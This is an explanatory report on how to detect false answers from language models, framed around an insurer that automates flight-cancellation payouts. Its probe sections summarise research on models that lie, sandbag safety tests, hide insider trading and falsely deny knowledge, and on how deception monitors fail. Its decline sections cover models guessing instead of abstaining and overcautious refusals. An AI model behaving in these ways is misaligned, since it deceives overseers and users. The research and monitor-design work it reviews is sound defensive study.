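Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. They ran six models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on each set, for a total of 30 combinations. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and one more, with almost no randomness, as the model's actual answer. GPT-4 judged whether this answer was right by comparing it with a reference answer.

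Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations. Computing semantic entropy for all 392 of the insurer's payouts would take 3,920 additional runs, plus more runs to compare the answers.

The researchers consider 0.790 a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the wrong answers also included consistent errors, which it isn't suited to detecting. There is reason to expect worse results for the insurer, though. The researchers withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes when they could read them, so the models answered from memory. The insurer's model works from notices and news articles, and if it misreads a notice, it may misread it the same way ten times.

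### Later re-evaluations

An AUROC depends on which answers the researchers count as false. Many studies have decided this with ROUGE, which scores the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. If the reference answer is "fog" and the model writes "the airline cancelled the flight because of heavy fog at the airport", the ROUGE score is about 0.15. This is below the usual threshold of 0.3, so this correct answer counts as false.

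*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with human judgements on 200 answers, in a sample that deliberately included cases where ROUGE and a language-model grader disagreed. Only about 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as errors were errors according to the human annotators, compared with 74% for the language model. The researchers then used both graders to re-evaluate six detection methods on two small models. On one set of questions, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 under ROUGE to 0.584 under the language model. (The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9%, which is relative to the lower score; relative to the original score it is 31%.)

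Semantic entropy held up best. Its average fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral's model and rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760, for Llama. These changes do little to undermine the 2024 results, because Farquhar and colleagues graded the sentence-length answers with GPT-4, not ROUGE. More awkwardly, simple measures of answer length often matched or beat semantic entropy. However, the re-evaluation counted every refusal to answer as an error, which works against any method that treats ten identical refusals as a sign of certainty.

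Answer length matters because it can affect both the detector and the grader. Long answers have low total probabilities and little overlap with short reference answers, so a detector that reacts only to length will appear to find errors. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that any bias shared by the two distorts the AUROC in a consistent direction, which more data will not average out. The paper suggests that using a language model as the grader may not solve this either. For example, if the detector uses confidence stated in words, both might react to the style of an answer.

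Results also vary a lot between tasks. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.769 for a one-billion-weight Llama model on one benchmark, compared with 0.618 for the probability of the whole answer. On another benchmark, semantic entropy scored only 0.540, close to guessing, because nearly all the model's answers were wrong and a detector had few correct ones to distinguish from them.

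Most newer methods keep the basic idea of semantic entropy and refine it. Some, such as kernel language entropy, measure how similar answers are instead of sorting them into strict groups. Semantic density, a related method, scored 0.760 on the first of those benchmarks, which is within the margin of error of semantic entropy's score. For an insurer that can see only a model's text, the discrete version of semantic entropy still seems a reasonable place to start.

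### Calibration

AUROC measures only how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. If a model assigned 99% confidence to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but the insurer could not take the 98% literally. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. In the statistician Dawid's example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain.

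The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share right − average confidence|

where *n* is the number of answers in a bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 at a confidence of 0.6, of which 24 are right. In the first bin, the share right is 0.75, so the gap is 0.15. In the second there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

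A confidence score can have a low ECE and still be useless. If the insurer's model attached a confidence of 98% to each of its 10,000 outputs, its ECE would be 0, because 98% of them are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5, because every output has the same score. Only half of the 392 "cancelled" outputs are true, so the insurer needs to measure calibration on the payouts separately.

Semantic entropy has the opposite weakness. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, it ranked answers much better than the probability of the whole answer did, but its ECE was worse (45% compared with 29%). Entropy is not a probability, so it needs adjustment before it can serve as a good one. Using such scores to set a limit for automatic payment requires checked cases from the insurer's own flights. Conformal methods offer statistical guarantees for such a limit.

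Language models tend to be better calibrated before their final training than afterwards. During *pretraining*, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. If its probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would improve its predictions, so pretraining favours good calibration. Developers then train the model further, often with human ratings of its outputs, to make it more helpful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and clearly worse calibration after reinforcement learning. The same kind of training has reduced other false outputs, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so developers have reason to accept the worse calibration.

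### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace guessing to both stages of training. Pretraining would produce false statements even if the text contained none. Their argument compares writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of recognising one. Any language model can be turned into a classifier for this task, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

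error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The misclassification rate is for an even mix of valid statements and random errors. V and E are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures one form of miscalibration. If someone's birthday doesn't appear in the training text, no classifier can recognise it. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny, and pretraining keeps δ small. The error rate on such birthdays must therefore be high. Under simplified assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

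Further training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", which would break the calibration that the proof relies on. The researchers think that the usual tests discourage this answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at most. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores.

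The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty L for each wrong answer and state the penalty in the question. A guess with probability *p* of being right then gains p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is positive only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four leading models of late 2025 with 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard: the model answers twice, checks whether the two answers are consistent, and declines if they aren't. The published scores imply the following shares of all questions:

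| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the four models. It also removed some right answers, which lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score.

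Stating the penalty also made the models decline more often, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. An insurer that tells its model to output "cancelled" only when it is 90% sure therefore can't assume that 90% of those outputs will be true.

The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores penalise caution. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from those scores, because nobody trained a model under the alternative rule. The researchers acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, but an insurer with a fixed prompt could easily include one.

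### How well current models decline

Some models have become much better at declining to answer instead of answering wrongly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. It also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model didn't get right. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 28%, while the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%. The newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

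Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong, which is more than two thirds of the questions it does not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon is less accurate but more cautious. It has the highest net score, 54, which together with its hallucination rate of 11% implies that it gets about 59% right and only 5% wrong. For automatic payouts, the insurer might well prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

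A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate isn't enough by itself. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that training a model to decline can make it overcautious or leave it too ready to answer. More computation doesn't necessarily help. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models would decline robot instructions that they should not carry out, and GPT-5.4 models declined less often at higher reasoning effort.

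Models differ widely even on a simple test. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented microbe names and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. Individual models still classified anywhere from 0.5% to 92% of the names. The insurer could compare models in the same way, using invented flight numbers, but it would also have to decide how to handle an "I don't know" answer. If the decision rule treats that answer as "not cancelled", a cautious model will cause fewer false triggers, but it will cause a false block each time it gives that answer for a flight that was cancelled.

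### Errors without signs of uncertainty

Some false answers are as stable as true ones. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) studied false answers to questions that the models could otherwise answer correctly. Between 10% and 40% of these false answers counted as "certain", even at the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) found a similar range, 9% to 43%, across different models, prompts and measures of certainty, including semantic entropy. Many right answers had low certainty, so a stricter threshold would also have held back more right answers. The two-answer safeguard has the same weakness in stronger models, where between 9% and 20% of all questions still received a wrong answer that had passed the consistency check.

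The wording of a question can also lead a model to a false answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist. The models wrongly treated a concept as real in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. An insurer that asks "Why did the airline cancel flight 418?" assumes the cancellation it wants to check, and repeating the question ten times would repeat that assumption. The insurer would do better to ask first whether any notice mentions the flight, and then what the notice states. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method by rephrasing the question between runs, which might expose answers that depend on the wording.

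Rephrasing won't help if the evidence is stale or incomplete. Kota's models would probably have given the same wrong answer about Glen Powell a hundred times from the same ten articles. If the insurer's model relies on a noon notice that lists flight 418 as cancelled, it will give ten confident answers in favor of paying, even if the airline reinstated the flight at two.

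## Can falsehood be detected in a model's internal activations?

A model that gives the same false answer ten times shows no uncertainty in its text, but its activations might still differ from those behind a true answer. Researchers look for such differences with probes, which take a model's activations as input and predict a property of the statement the model is processing, such as whether the statement is false. Unlike circuit tracing, a probe doesn't explain how the model reached its output. Probing takes far less computation than running the model ten times, because the model computes the activations anyway.

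Researchers have built probes for two purposes that are easy to confuse. An *error probe* is meant to detect that a statement is false or that the model lacks the answer. A *deception probe* is meant to detect that a model outputs one thing while its activations represent another. A probe that works well for one purpose may be useless for the other.

### How to build a linear probe

The simplest probes are linear. To build one that recognises false statements, the insurer would take four steps:

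1. Collect statements that it knows to be true or false, on several topics, with about as many true ones as false ones.
2. Run the model on each statement and record the activations at one layer (one of the successive stages of the network), usually at the last token. This list of numbers is the activation vector *h*. For a model with 7 billion weights, it typically has around 4,000 entries.
3. Find a list of weights *w*, one for each activation, and a constant *b* such that sigmoid(w·h + b) is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones.
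4. Test the result on a topic that was not in the training data.

To compute w·h, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts any number z into a number between 0 and 1. In an example with only three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.5, −0.4) and b = −0.3, so w·h + b = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.6. The sigmoid of 0.6 is about 0.65, so the probe's estimate is about a 65% chance that the statement is true.

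The weights *w* define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far *h* lies along it. Researchers call the direction a "truth direction" if activations for true statements lie towards one end and those for false statements towards the other.

The fourth step matters because a probe can do well on its training topic by using a shortcut. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Lies* that many directions fit the training data if there are fewer training statements than activations. A probe trained only on statements about cities might learn which city and country names belong together, which would not help it detect false statements about flights.

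### Early truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell describe an early falsehood classifier in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, including cities, companies, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false sentences by swapping in a value from another row of the source table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their classifier was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, and they always tested it on a topic it had not been trained on.

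On average, the classifier labelled 71% to 83% of the sentences correctly, depending on the language model, compared with 50% for guessing. With Facebook's OPT-6.7b, it reached 81% on cities and companies but only 61% on animals. When Azaria and Mitchell instead gave OPT a few solved examples and asked it whether each sentence was true, it answered correctly about 54% of the time. The activations therefore carried information that was missing from the model's answers.

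Azaria and Mitchell explain that a model can generate a statement that its activations mark as false because it outputs each word before it has worked out the rest of the sentence. After "Pluto is the smallest", for example, there are few truthful ways to continue. They also explain that a model would represent falsehood because this helps it predict what comes next. In ordinary text, a correction is more likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" than "The Earth orbits the sun".

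In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already tried to find a truth direction without labels. They worried that people who label statements make mistakes, and that a model trained to please them may learn to repeat those mistakes. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

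CCS turns each question into a pair, such as "Did the airline cancel flight 418? Yes" and "Did the airline cancel flight 418? No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for the "no" versions, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. It then chooses *w* and *b* to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

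(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

Here p_yes and p_no are the probe's probabilities that the "yes" version and the "no" version are true. The first square is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so for each test the researchers used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

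Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for their bias towards one option, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tested misleading prompts, which put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. With these prompts, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS applied to the same model did not fall.

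CCS has not proved dependable. EleutherAI, a research group, reports that CCS's performance varies greatly between runs, datasets and models, so finding a good probe can take many attempts. A more basic problem, explained in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), is that CCS finds a prominent feature that differs between the two versions of a question, but that feature need not be the model's knowledge. For example, if each prompt mentions what a passenger believes about the flight, "agrees with the passenger" also holds for exactly one of the two versions, so it satisfies the formula as well as truth does.

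In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark went back to labelled statements and used an even simpler probe, in which *w* is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. This probe identified truth directions better than other linear methods. They concluded from these probes, visualisations and causal tests that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly.

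### Errors and lies

In most of these experiments, the model processed sentences that somebody else had written. Detecting a lie is a different task, and it requires a definition of lying. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), a collection of lies by language models, counts a model's assertion as a lie if the model believes it to be false. It takes the model's belief to be whatever the model consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also infers beliefs from consistent answers. It acknowledges a debate about whether language models have beliefs, but reports that larger models pass its consistency checks more often.

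With this definition, a false "cancelled" for a flight that departed can have at least three internal causes:

| Why the model outputs "cancelled" | State of the model | Probe that might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| It goes along with an insistent customer, although its activations represent a departure | It represents one thing and outputs another | Deception probe |
| No notice mentions the flight, and it guesses | It lacks the answer | Error probe |
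| Its only notice, from noon, lists the flight as cancelled | It holds a false belief | Neither |

The last row holds because a network's activations depend only on its weights and the text it is processing. The noon notice contains the same words whether or not the airline reinstated the flight at two, so *h* is the same in both cases, and so is w·h + b for any choice of *w* and *b*. An error probe might learn that old notices are risky in general, but the insurer could more easily check the date on the notice.

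Deception probes are also limited by how they are trained. Most later studies start from the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), they gave a model simple facts, such as a sentence about the blue whale, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one. They then trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received.

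The probe transferred well to more realistic cases, with an AUROC above 0.96 when a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. It also flagged some honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

Because the wording of the fact is the same under both instructions, this probe learns something closer to an intention to deceive than the difference between true and false sentences. An insurer's model that repeats the noon notice has no such intention, so its activations should resemble those of the honest examples. The same applies when the model repeats a common misconception it learned from its training text.

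### Near-perfect scores on clean tests

Recent error probes score very well under favourable conditions. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using four datasets of 400 items each, half true and half false. The probes were trained on 70% of the items.

| Dataset | Example or content | AUROC of the best linear probe |
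|---|---|---|
| Synthetic facts | "The capital of France is Paris" or "Berlin" | 0.998–1.000 |
| HaluEval-QA | Questions that come with a passage of evidence | 0.997–0.998 |
| FEVER | Claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes | 0.921–0.960 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions with wrong answers that resemble human errors | 0.904–0.915 |

The synthetic result is less impressive than it looks. Its 400 items draw on only 78 facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, so most of the facts in the test set almost certainly appeared in the training set too. No probe was tested on a dataset other than the one it was trained on.

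The HaluEval result is the most relevant to the insurer, whose model also works from documents. A wrong answer in HaluEval often conflicts with a passage the model has just processed, as it would if the insurer's model confused flight 418 with flight 481. The study also found that on HaluEval, attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier words, was more spread out in the first layer for false answers than for true ones. This measure had an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941 without a trained probe, but it did not work well on datasets without a passage.

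The main limitation is that the probe judged answers supplied by the datasets, whereas the insurer needs to check what its own model wrote. In Farquhar and colleagues' study, where the models generated their own answers, a classifier trained on activations did clearly worse than semantic entropy. Aiersilan found the opposite ranking, with no sampling method above 0.541, but those methods sampled fresh answers to the question and never used the supplied answer. Aiersilan attributes their poor scores to this set-up. The two results don't conflict, and the one with generated answers is closer to the insurer's problem.

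Deception probes can score just as high on ordinary test questions but much lower when the writing style changes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four of Google's Gemma 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion weights. The models answered 1,000 factual questions after being told either to be honest or to give false answers. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary test questions. When Kumar asked the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a poet or a robot, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the model with 4 billion weights and to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, for the largest.

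Kumar's explanation is that the original probes relied partly on differences in style between honest and dishonest answers, and that larger models, which follow style instructions more faithfully, overwrite those differences. New probes that also trained on four of the styles averaged 0.979 on the other four for the model with 4 billion weights, and 0.983 for the model with 27 billion.

For the largest model, most of this recovery from 0.485 came with a change of layer. The second experiment used activations from layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 a probe without any style training already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles. Varied training raised that average to 0.983, a smaller but still useful gain. An insurer that builds a probe should therefore test several layers on varied text before trusting one.

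A problem that is harder to fix is that Kumar's probe apparently detected the instruction to lie, or an intention that the instruction produced, rather than the falsehood of the answer. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" cases, the model gave the right answer despite the instruction, and the probe recognised these cases just as well as successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. Such a probe might flag a payout if somebody had hidden an instruction to lie in the notices, but it would do little to catch ordinary mistakes.

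### Does a probe measure truth?

Levinstein and Herrmann raised a general form of this problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). A probe learns whatever separates the true training examples from the false ones, which may merely correlate with truth. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's probes misclassified negated versions of sentences from the probes' own training data.

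A probe that detects only whether the place names in a sentence belong together will do well on affirmative sentences. "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" is true and its names match, while in a false affirmative sentence about Oranjestad they usually don't. The probe will fail on "Oranjestad is not a city in Aruba", where the names match but the sentence is false.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) attributes the problem to the training data. It finds that a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with another direction that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. In a simplified version, let *t* be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let *s* be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Suppose the activations contain both *t* and the product *t × s*. For affirmative statements, *s* is 1, so the two quantities are identical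 and training can't distinguish them. If the probe weights them equally, its score is 2*t* for affirmative statements and 0 for negated ones, so it can't classify negations. If it relies entirely on *t × s*, it gets every negation wrong. Training on both kinds of statement separates the two quantities.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) applies similar reasoning to models that have learned to lie through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain outputs. Taufeeque and colleagues had found that after reinforcement learning, the average AUROC of deception probes on unfamiliar data fell to 0.376 across four models, even though nobody had trained the models to evade the probes. A score below 0.5 means that the probe ranks most pairs the wrong way round. Such a score alone does not show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

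Jayabahu tested this with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival asks for it. Training rewards the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to lie to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning it ranked the two classes in the wrong order almost every time. When Jayabahu trained the probe on both kinds of conversation, its AUROC on the same test cases was 1.000.

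In the ally conversations, the secret value and the required answer are always the same, so those conversations could not show whether the first probe had learned to detect the truth or to predict the required answer. With rivals, the value and the answer are opposites, so the score of 0.006 is what one would expect from a probe that predicts the required answer.

The insurer could easily make the same mistake. If it trains a probe only on flights where its model's output was right, "the airline cancelled the flight" and "the model will output 'cancelled'" are either both true or both false in every example. The probe might then only repeat the model's output, so it could pass every test on correct outputs and miss all the false ones. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes were perfect on honest answers but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of conversations with a rival.

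The mixed probe had advantages that a real monitor might lack. It had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations in which the model lied. The prompt also contained the secret value, so the probe may have read a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers. Mixed probes still reached 1.000 in the later layers of some models, although none of the models lied reliably in that version. Jayabahu claims only that a score below 0.5 does not by itself show that the truth has disappeared from the activations, and does not claim that the same ambiguity caused the failures Taufeeque and colleagues reported.

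*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), however, concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its statement is true. If so, the activations when a model confidently recalls a wrong fact would look much like those when it recalls a correct one. This would fit the Karpathy example, in which a familiar name was enough to activate Claude's "known answer" units.

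Levinstein and Herrmann's objection therefore still limits what a probe's score can mean. Better training data can rule out a particular rival explanation, such as that the probe is tracking negation or the expected answer, but only if somebody has thought of that explanation. The insurer would need test cases in which truth differs from each feature the probe might be tracking instead, including flights that departed although several notices called them cancelled.

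### Liars' Bench

Most of the lies in the previous experiments came from one kind of instruction. Liars' Bench offers more variety, with seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest answers that four models wrote themselves. Probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions performed close to chance on most of the datasets when researchers set the alarm threshold so that only 1% of ordinary answers would trigger it.

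In the hardest dataset, a model is asked about hazardous topics and denies knowing answers that it has shown it can give. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12. A similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked the answers well but caught none of the lies at the strict threshold. The best detector on the benchmark overall, another language model that judges the transcripts, could not detect these lies because a false "I do not know the answer" reads exactly like an honest one.

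In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) propose a different source of training data. They had small Llama models play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They then took the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction, which requires no labelled lies. Probes that used only the main directions of variation among these characters generally transferred better to new datasets than probes that used all the activations.

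Al Zami and colleagues extended this idea to larger models and tested it on Liars' Bench. Their direction, built partly from new characters who deny what they know, separated lies from honest replies better than probes trained on a single dataset for three of the four models. On the hazardous questions, it mostly responded to wording. Of Llama's 139 lies in that dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge, so a program that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge would have an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations.

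To remove the effect of wording, the researchers compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all of which read "I do not know the answer." They also built a second direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer. They put the same denial after each question, then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth.

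That is some evidence that activations can expose a lie that leaves no trace in the text, but the researchers built the direction with the benchmark's own question format and denial sentence. Overall detection rates were also modest. At thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of any model's lies.

### One probe or several?

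These results may occur because "deception" covers several different things. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on a Gemma model, varying the instructions, the training facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, far more than any other factor.

They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative set of instructions raised it to 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The largest gain was on a set of questions from the MASK benchmark, where a probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697 and the standard probe scored 0.374.

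0.797 is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how it performed on that dataset. Keeping the best of many probes raises the score even if some of the differences between them are due to chance. In another experiment, with synthetic data, the researchers knew the type of deception in advance, and the matching probe often beat the standard one. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception to look for and choose probes for those.

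This advice is sensible for an insurer mainly concerned about sycophancy. An organisation worried about every kind of falsehood would have to run many probes, and their false alarms would add up. If ten probes each independently flag 1% of honest answers, together they flag nearly 10%.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) are more hopeful about general probes in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Their probe, trained on role-playing scenarios, had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets of answers about insider trading, and 0.606 on a dataset of deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on those three datasets, using the same 100 main directions of variation from the role-play data, scored between 0.869 and 0.950. So the activations contained the relevant information, but training on the role-play data gave the original probe the wrong direction.

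They then had a language model describe each of the 100 directions in words and rate how likely it was to apply outside role-play. Restricting a probe to the 19 highest-rated directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one of the insider trading datasets, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. They tested only one model, with 8 billion weights.

### Probes in production

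Some developers already use probes in production to monitor for misuse, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). Servers process requests in batches of varying size, often with less numerical precision than the developers used in training, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations. The researchers trained 768 probes and found that these differences were harmless for probes that read the prompt's activations.

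*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such monitors as appealingly efficient because they don't need a second language model to process the whole output. Mahadik and Skapars note that a probe typically triggers a classifier that uses more compute, and that this reduces false alarms. The insurer could copy this arrangement by using a probe to choose which payouts to check against the airport's records.

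However, the use of probes in production does not show that they can catch false answers. A misuse monitor detects harmful requests and responses, and developers can collect labelled examples of those in advance. But whether flight 418 departed is a fact about the world, and the prompt may not contain enough information to determine it. Probes can also fail when someone optimises a model or its inputs against them.

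The insurer's most immediate obstacle is getting access to the model's activations, which a probe needs. Most companies that buy a model's outputs receive only text, sometimes with token probabilities. The provider could run a probe and return its score with each answer, but the insurer would have to rely on the provider's choice of training data and threshold for the probe.

Alternatively, the insurer could run a model with public weights on its own computers. This need not be expensive. Aiersilan ran all the experiments with compressed models on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. But the insurer could not use a more accurate model if its weights were not public, and it would need a new probe each time it changed models.

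## Does agreement among several models show that an answer is true?

An insurer that can't run a probe can still buy answers from several companies' models and compare them. If three models process the same airline notices and all output "cancelled", that looks like better evidence than one model's answer. How much better depends on how often the models make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure when the right answers become known. Prediction markets are suitable for this because every contract eventually pays out on one answer. A model that settles the contracts also has much the same task as the insurer's model, since both must work out from published reports whether something happened.

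### Single models on prediction markets

Chainlink, a company that supplies oracles, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 on 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a system that rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected whole web pages and had the model reason its way to an answer. Its accuracy was 89.3% overall, 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. The system had trouble with questions that required counting or ordering events, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about the cryptocurrency Dogecoin more than three times in March.

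Polymarket relies on an optimistic oracle called UMA, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it. UMA's developers built a "Truth Bot" that sends open questions to a search-based language model, and questions about sports or prices to a program that queries the official data. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) reports that the bot was right on about 78% of more than 3,000 markets, up from about 60% for a prototype about a year earlier. The bot was right on 95% when markets that ended in a 50:50 split or were "too early" to settle were excluded, and on 72% of questions about whether or how often somebody says a certain word. At the time, it was still running alongside the human proposers without submitting answers.

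The gap between 78% and 95% matters to the insurer because its model can also answer too early. For example, it might report at noon that a flight is cancelled, and the airline might reinstate the flight at two. It is unclear from UMA's posts whether the 95% excludes premature markets based on their final settlement or on the bot's own answer. If the bot itself outputs "too early", the insurer can wait, but if only the final settlement shows that the question was premature, the insurer finds out after it has paid.

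In both tests, companies assessed their own systems, using models that have since been replaced by newer ones. Chainlink included only markets with more than $100,000 in trades, which tend to attract press coverage. Kota points out that Chainlink also did not filter out events GPT-4o might have learned about in training. UMA's bot compared its answers with market prices, so some of its accuracy may come from traders' knowledge.

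Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, ran a harder test on 259 Polymarket markets in which someone had challenged the proposed answer. Five models with web search answered each question three times. DeepSeek V3.1's majority answer matched the final result in 89.6% of cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's in 88.0% and GPT-4o's in 78.4%. All five models predate 2026, and only an instruction in the prompt kept them from using articles published after the vote.

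A mismatch was not always a clear error. People traded more than $200 million on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket and trousers to a NATO summit, and UMA's voters ruled "no" despite protests from traders.

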